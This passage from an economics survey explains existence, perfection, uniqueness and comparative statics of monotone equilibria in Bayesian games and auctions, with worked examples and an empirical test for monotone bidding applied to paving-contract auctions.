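Raising the first bid is worthwhile if the second bid is 0 but not if it is 1. A higher first bid leaves less surplus on the first unit, so any surplus on a second unit adds more utility. When the second bid is 1, the second unit yields no surplus, so this benefit disappears.

Best replies are nevertheless monotone in the new order. Let Pₖ(bₖ) be the probability of winning at least k units, and write the utility function as u(x) = (1 − e^(−rx))/r. With two units, the expected utility is

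w₁(b₁, t) + e^(rb₁) w₂(b₂, t)

where w₁ = P₁(b₁)u(t₁ − b₁) and w₂ = P₂(b₂)u(t₂ − b₂)e^(−rt₁). The first bid affects the second term only through the factor e^(rb₁), which is why Reny assumes constant absolute risk aversion. In the new order, w₂ never falls as the type rises, and neither does the increase in w₁ from a higher first bid.

Let b be a best bid for type t and b′ a best bid for a higher type t′, and suppose b₁ > b₁′ but b₂ ≤ b₂′. We want to show that the join (b₁, b₂′) is also best for t′. Since t weakly prefers b to (b₁′, b₂),

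w₁(b₁, t) − w₁(b₁′, t) + (e^(rb₁) − e^(rb₁′))w₂(b₂, t) ≥ 0

Neither part falls when we replace t with t′, so the inequality also holds for t′. It still holds when we replace b₂ with b₂′, because w₂(b₂′, t′) is at least w₂(b₂, t′); otherwise t′ would do better by bidding (b₁′, b₂) instead of b′. This means that (b₁, b₂′) is at least as good for t′ as b′.

This argument uses the fact that b₂′ is part of a best bid. It fails in the table because raising the second bid from 0 to 1 there reduces w₂ to zero. Reny proves that the join is best for t′ in the other cases too, and for any number of units. By Theorem 4.1, the auction then has a monotone equilibrium on any finite grid of bids.

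Milgrom and Weber's theorem implied that the auction has a pure equilibrium on a grid, but not that it has a monotone one. Without monotonicity, the equilibria might have no pure limit as the grid becomes finer. Reny's result supplies the monotone equilibria needed to show that a pure equilibrium also exists when bidders can bid any nonnegative number.

### Prices that rise with cost

A firm that sets a price p may know both its unit cost c and something about demand, x. A higher cost is a reason to charge more, but the effect of x may be unclear because news that raises demand for one product may lower it for another.

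Reny divides the firms into two groups. Products in the same group are substitutes, so when one firm raises its price, another firm in its group sells at least as much as before and would lose no more customers than before by raising its own price. Costs are affiliated within each group and independent across groups. Information about demand may be correlated across firms but is independent of costs. Reny makes no assumption about whether a higher x raises or lowers demand.

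Let D be demand for the firm's product and V its expected profit. The effect of cost on the gain from a slightly higher price is

∂²V/∂c∂p = −E[∂D/∂p] + ∂E[D]/∂c + (p − c) ∂E[∂D/∂p]/∂c

The first term is positive because demand falls with price, and losing a customer matters less when that customer costs more to serve. The other two terms are at least zero for prices above cost if the other firms' prices rise with their own costs. A firm with a high cost expects other firms in its group to have high costs too, and therefore to charge more.

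The effect of x on the gain from a higher price may have either sign, but its size is bounded. Reny therefore finds a constant γ > 0 such that the effect of cost still dominates if x rises by at most γ times as much as c. The type (c′, x′) is higher than (c, x) if

0 ≤ x′ − x ≤ γ(c′ − c)

For example, suppose a firm's costs tell it nothing about the other firms, and it expects to sell 1.5 − 0.5x − p units at price p. Its best price is (1.5 − 0.5x + c)/2, and γ = 1 satisfies the condition. Compare four possible types:

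| Cost | Demand information | Best price | Compared with the type in the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 | |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.825 | Higher |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | Not ranked |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | Not ranked |

The firm's best price never falls as its type rises in the new order, although it can fall as x rises. Two types with the same x are always ranked by cost, so there is an equilibrium in which, for any fixed x, each firm's price never falls as its cost rises. The theorem does not establish how prices respond to demand information alone.

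Theorem 4.1 would not apply under the simpler order that ranks only types with the same x. The countable list of types that G.3 requires could then cover only countably many values of x, which together have probability zero. The new order can also rank types whose values of x differ slightly, so a list of types with rational components is enough.

We also can't find a mixed equilibrium and then use single crossing in cost to show that it must be pure. To show that a firm's best price rises with its cost, we assume that the other firms' prices rise with their costs, which might not be true in an arbitrary mixed equilibrium.

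### Types with positive probability

When some types have positive probability, there may be no pure equilibrium. Reny shows that a monotone mixed equilibrium still exists if the other assumptions of Theorem 4.1 hold and each player has suitable monotone best replies when the opponents use monotone mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is monotone if any two actions that the same type might choose can be ranked, and every action a higher type might choose is at least as high as every action a lower type might choose.

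The proof gives each player whose type t has positive probability an additional private number z, which is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and has no effect on payoffs. It then orders the pairs (t, z) like words in a dictionary, first by t and then, if t is the same, by z. No pair has positive probability, so Theorem 4.1 gives an equilibrium in which actions never fall as the pair rises. An observer who sees only t sees a monotone mixed strategy, in which only types with positive probability need to randomise.

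The earlier auction of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues with no pure equilibrium, in which values are 0 or 1 and bids are multiples of 1/12, is an example. A bidder with value 1 can use the additional number as follows:

| Additional number z | Bid | Expected payoff from this bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.19 | 1/12 | 0.72 |
| 0.19 to 0.66 | 2/12 | 0.72 |
| 0.66 to 1 | 3/12 | 0.72 |

If both bidders do this, all three bids earn a bidder with value 1 the same amount, and a bid of 4/12 earns only 0.67. The bids rise with z, although a higher z does not make a higher bid more attractive. Because the bidder is indifferent, any rule that assigned the same probabilities to the three bids would also be optimal, and the dictionary order selects a monotone one.

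Adding a private number cannot make best replies monotone if they fall with the original type. In the earlier auction with no monotone equilibrium, where the two values are (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0), suppose the rival bids 0 with value 0 and 3/10 with either higher value. A bidder with value 1/2 must bid at least 3/10 to have a chance of winning, but a bidder with value 1 knows the rival will bid 0, so 1/10 is the best bid. The theorem's condition on best replies therefore fails.

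## What a monotone equilibrium leaves undetermined

The theorems of Athey, McAdams and Reny guarantee at least one monotone equilibrium. That equilibrium may depend on bids that nobody has a good reason to make, and the game may have several others. The theorems also don't establish how play changes when costs or beliefs change, or whether people actually play this way. Answering these questions usually takes stronger assumptions than proving existence does.

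### Bids that nobody has reason to make

In *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection*, He, Sun and Xu (2026) describe a first-price auction in which two bidders can bid any whole number from 0 to 8. Bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 5, bidder 2's is uniform between 7 and 8, and a coin flip decides ties. Suppose bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 could win only by bidding at least 6, which would lose money. If bidder 2's value is 7.5, bidding 6 earns 1.5, while bidding 5 would tie and earn 1.25 on average. These strategies form an equilibrium, which is trivially monotone because each bidder's bid is constant.

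But a bid of 5 can never earn bidder 1 a profit. A bid of 0 never loses money and sometimes wins if bidder 2 also bids 0, so it weakly dominates a bid of 5. An equilibrium is admissible if almost no type chooses a weakly dominated action.

In any admissible equilibrium of this auction, the price is at most 4 instead of 6. When dominated bids are ruled out, bidder 1 bids at most 4, and bids exactly 4 only with a value above 4, which has probability 1/5. A bid of 4 by bidder 2 therefore wins at least 90% of the time. If bidder 2's value is 7.5, a bid of 4 earns at least 3.15, compared with 2.5 from a bid of 5. Bidding 4 is also better than bidding 5 at all of bidder 2's other values.

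He and colleagues look for monotone equilibria that are also perfect, a requirement Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975. In a perfect equilibrium with finitely many actions, almost every type's action stays optimal when opponents play each of their other actions by mistake with some small probability. This need only hold for one sequence of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero. If bidder 2 might bid 0 by mistake, bidder 1 strictly prefers 0 to 5, so the equilibrium above is not perfect. With finitely many actions, every perfect equilibrium is admissible.

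*Suppose there are finitely many actions and the types have a joint density. A perfect monotone equilibrium exists if, whenever the opponents use monotone strategies, each player's interim payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and type and is supermodular in the player's own action.*

The auction above meets these conditions, so it also has an admissible monotone equilibrium. Two counterexamples show that single crossing and quasisupermodularity alone do not guarantee such an equilibrium.

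In one of them, two players with independent uniform types each choose action 1 or 2. If player 2 switches from 1 to 2 at type x, player 1's gain from choosing 2 is

(7/4 − 2x)(1 + x/6 − 2t/3)

where t is player 1's type. The second factor is always positive, so all types of player 1 agree on which action is better, and single crossing holds. In the only monotone equilibrium, x is 7/8 and every type of player 1 is indifferent. This indifference is fragile. Player 1's gain rises with t when player 2 chooses 1 and falls with t when player 2 chooses 2, and at x = 7/8 the two effects cancel exactly. If player 2 makes mistakes that leave some type of player 1 indifferent, the gain strictly falls with t, so lower types choose the higher action.

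The other counterexample has increasing differences but lacks supermodularity. Player 1 chooses (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), and an even gamble between (0, 1) and (1, 0) weakly dominates the other two actions. A monotone strategy can't use both (0, 1) and (1, 0), because neither is higher than the other, so a monotone strategy that avoids weakly dominated actions must be constant. Player 2 also has two undominated actions, and the best replies cycle as in matching pennies. The game does have a monotone equilibrium, in which player 1 switches from (0, 0) to (1, 1) at type 4/5. Player 2 can't predict which of the two player 1 will choose, because that depends on player 1's type, but both actions are weakly dominated.

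Perfect monotone equilibria exist in McAdams's uniform-price auctions with independent types and risk-neutral bidders. With risk-averse bidders and private values, they exist under Reny's special order on types but may not exist under the usual order. Existence results by He and colleagues also cover a class of first-price auctions, all-pay auctions and price competition with affiliated types and a continuum of actions. With infinitely many actions, perfection guarantees only that each equilibrium action is a limit of undominated actions, and the action may itself be dominated.

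### When there is only one equilibrium

The matching game that illustrated the SCC has at least three monotone equilibria: both players always choose high, both always choose low, or both switch from low to high at type 1/2. Types affect only beliefs in that game, so a player's choice depends only on what they expect the opponent to do.

Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, prove uniqueness when a player's own type matters more than the opponents' strategies. They use two bounds on the gain from a higher action a over a lower action a′:

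- Whatever strategies the opponents use, the gain rises by at least φ₁(a − a′) for each unit by which the player's type rises.
- If the opponents switch from one list of monotone strategies to another, the gain changes by at most φ₂(a − a′) times the distance between the lists. With finitely many actions, this distance is the largest gap between corresponding jump points.

*If φ₂ is less than φ₁, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is monotone.*

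The earlier auction with two uniform values and bids of 0 and 1/4 shows why. If the rival switches to the higher bid at x, a bidder with value v gains v/2 − (1 + x)/8 from bidding high. This gain is zero at v = (1 + x)/4, so the bidder's best jump point moves only a quarter as far as the rival's.

There can be at most one equilibrium here, because taking best responses brings any two different strategy profiles closer together. Two equilibria would stay the same distance apart, since each is a best response to itself. The same property makes repeated best responses converge. Starting from 0, for example, they go to 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328, approaching 1/3.

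For games with payoffs that vary smoothly enough with actions, Mason and Valentinyi derive a sufficient condition that we can check from payoffs and beliefs:

δ > ιω + νκ

Here δ is the rate at which a higher type makes higher actions more attractive, and ω is an upper bound on how much a player's own action can change the payoff. The number ι measures how quickly a player's beliefs change with type, κ is an upper bound on the effect of opponents' actions on the gain, and ν is the highest density of any opponent's type. The term ιω accounts for a higher type's different beliefs, which may favour lower actions. The term νκ accounts for changes in opponents' strategies, which matter more when many types lie close to a jump point.

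This condition doesn't require affiliation or strategic complements, and types may even be negatively correlated. But it fails when types are highly correlated or when opponents' actions matter much more than a player's own type. Global games, in which players observe slightly noisy signals of the same state, get uniqueness in nearly the opposite way. They rely on signals that are very close together, on strategic complements, and on some types having a strictly dominant action.

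Auctions with a continuum of bids violate the smoothness assumption, so Mason and Valentinyi restrict bidders in these auctions to strategies whose slopes lie between two fixed positive bounds. They call this restriction their most awkward assumption.

### How far an equilibrium moves

Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, also use a contraction, but they compare the effects of actions with each other instead of with the effect of type. They assume that player i's marginal payoff from raising their own action falls at a rate of at least σᵢ as that action rises. Let τᵢⱼ be the most that a one-unit change in player j's action can change this marginal payoff. The same change then moves player i's best action by at most τᵢⱼ/σᵢ.

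The equilibrium is unique if the matrix of these ratios has a spectral radius below 1, which means that the effects of a change die out as players keep responding to each other. This holds whenever each player's ratios sum to less than 1. With two players, only the product of their ratios has to be below 1, so one player may respond strongly if the other responds weakly.

Take three firms that sell at a price of 1 minus total output. A firm with unit cost θ pays θq + q²/2 to produce q. If it expects its rivals to produce R in total, its best output is

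q = (1 − θ − R)/3

The firm's two ratios are each 1/3 and add up to 2/3, which is less than 1, so there is only one equilibrium no matter how the costs are correlated. But if costs are correlated, the SCC can fail, as it did for two firms earlier, and this equilibrium may not be monotone. If the game satisfies the SCC and types have a bounded density, the unique equilibrium must be the monotone one that Athey's theorem guarantees.

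The contraction also limits how far the equilibrium can move when beliefs change. Suppose the costs of the three firms are independent and their average rises by 0.1. If the firms didn't change their strategies, each would produce 0.033 less on average, and a firm whose own cost hadn't changed would respond by producing 0.022 more. Each further round of responses is at most 2/3 as large as the one before, so the total change is at most

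0.022 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 0.067

The actual increase is only 0.013, because each firm's expansion leads the others to cut back. In general, Su and Xu bound the change in strategies by a constant times the change in beliefs, measured by how much probability has to move and how far. So if someone estimates the distribution of types from data, a small error can't change the predicted strategies by much. But we can't tell from the bound whether actions will rise or fall.

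### Strategic complements and the direction of change

We can often predict the direction when actions are strategic complements, meaning that each player wants to do more when the others do more. In *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Vives and Van Zandt go beyond Vives's 1990 existence theorem by proving that there are a greatest and a least equilibrium, both monotone in type. Their assumptions are close to those of Athey's Theorem 3, but they use the weaker condition on beliefs instead of affiliation and allow types to be discrete or have several dimensions.

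The proof constructs the greatest equilibrium. It starts with every type of every player choosing the highest possible action, then repeatedly replaces each player's strategy with the greatest best response to the others' strategies. No action can rise in the first round, and none can rise later because players respond to lower actions by choosing lower actions themselves. The actions converge to an equilibrium. The strategies start above every other equilibrium and never fall below one, so the limit is the greatest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest actions and using least best responses gives the least equilibrium.

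If a change in beliefs raises every best response, it raises the actions in every round, and so it also raises the greatest and least equilibria. For example, suppose two firms have independent costs and sell 1 − p + P/2 units, where p is a firm's own price and P is its rival's. A firm with unit cost c charges

p = (1 + c + E[P]/2)/2

The table follows the average price from a starting price of 2:

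| Average cost | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

If the average cost rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a firm whose own cost hasn't changed charges 0.05 more, because it expects its rival to charge more. Unlike in the quantity game, the firms' responses reinforce each other.

*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (1990) shows that the greatest and least equilibria also bound what players can do if they merely expect each other to be rational. Under many kinds of learning, play eventually stays within the same bounds. But an equilibrium between those two may move in the opposite direction to them. The greatest equilibrium may also be inadmissible. In a game by He and colleagues, both players choose the higher of two actions in the greatest equilibrium,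 although that action is weakly dominated.

First-price auctions fall outside this theory because a bidder may respond to a higher rival bid by raising or lowering their own. Suppose a bidder has a value of 5 and can bid only whole numbers. The best reply to a rival bid of 2 is 3, and the best reply to a rival bid of 4 is 4. If the rival bids 6, winning would lose money, so any losing bid is optimal, including 0. Starting from the highest bids therefore needn't produce a falling sequence, and there may be no greatest equilibrium. The SCC can still hold, as it did for the quantity-setting firms with independent costs.

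### When players move in turn

All the existence theorems so far concern players who move at the same time. In a sequential game, an early action also reveals something about a player's type, and this can reverse the effect of type on the best action.

For example, suppose a buyer can buy one unit in each of three periods. The price is 0.9 in the first period. In both later periods, the seller charges 3 if the buyer bought in the first period and 1 if not. A buyer who values each unit at 1 earns 0.1 by buying in the first period and nothing by waiting. A buyer who values each unit at 3 earns 2.1 by buying in the first period and 4 by waiting. So only the buyer with the lower value buys in the first period, although a higher value makes buying more attractive in any single period.

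Single crossing must therefore hold for the player's total payoff, including the effect of the current action on later play. Jeffrey Mensch has studied when sequential games with complementarities have equilibria that are monotone within each subgame.

### Testing for monotone strategies

Economists who estimate bidders' values from their bids usually assume monotone strategies. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*, test this assumption in games where types are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution. A player of type t who takes action b has an expected payoff of tP(b) − T(b), where P(b) is the expected share of the prize, or the probability of winning it, and T(b) is the expected payment. The first-order condition gives

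t = T′(b)/P′(b)

For a first-price auction, this is the earlier formula for recovering a bidder's value from recorded bids. Hsu and colleagues prove that a distribution of independent actions could come from a symmetric, smooth and strictly monotone equilibrium if and only if the formula assigns strictly higher types to higher actions. This holds for interior actions under regularity conditions on payoffs. They apply the approach to contests, contributions to a public good and quantity competition.

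Liu and Vuong's earlier test for auctions checks the shape of the integral of the implied type. Hsu and colleagues divide the range of actions into equal intervals and compare the weighted average of the implied type in every pair of intervals. The higher interval should have at least as high an average as the lower one. They repeat this with finer intervals and add up the squared violations, after adjusting each one for sampling error. To judge whether the total is too large to be chance, they resample whole auctions from the data. The method can also account for differences between auctions, such as contract size.

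They simulated auctions with two bidders and tested at the 10% level. The table shows how often the test rejected monotonicity:

| Implied value as the bid rises to 1 | 100 auctions | 250 auctions | 500 auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Peaks at 2.25, then falls to 2 | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Peaks at 2, then falls to 1.5 | 31% | 52% | 75% |
| Peaks at 1.89, then falls to 1.25 | 69% | 94% | 100% |

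The test rarely rejects monotone bidding by mistake, but it usually misses a mild violation even with 500 auctions.

Hsu and colleagues then apply the test to auctions of road-paving contracts, in which the lowest bid wins. Courts had established that cartels operated in Sweden and Finland during the years studied, while economists generally consider California's market competitive. In California, the test finds no strong evidence against monotonicity, and the lowest p-value is about 0.33. In Sweden, auctions with five bidders give a p-value of about 0.04, or between 0.08 and 0.09 after controlling for the area to be paved. Joint tests that include these auctions give p-values between 0.03 and 0.12.

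The lowest p-value for Finland is about 0.32. The authors call this weak evidence against monotonicity, but it is almost the same as the lowest value for California. The Finnish data contain at most 41 auctions for any given number of bidders, so the test may have too little data to detect a violation.

The Swedish result doesn't prove collusion by itself. The test also assumes that bidders are risk-neutral and have independent costs from the same distribution, and a rejection could mean that one of these assumptions is wrong.

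Recovering types from bids also requires assuming that bidders play the same equilibrium in every auction in the sample, which is hard to justify if there are several equilibria. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2022) test a different property, whether players' choices are consistent with strategic complements or substitutes, without restricting which equilibrium the players select. They apply their method to firms' decisions to enter a market.
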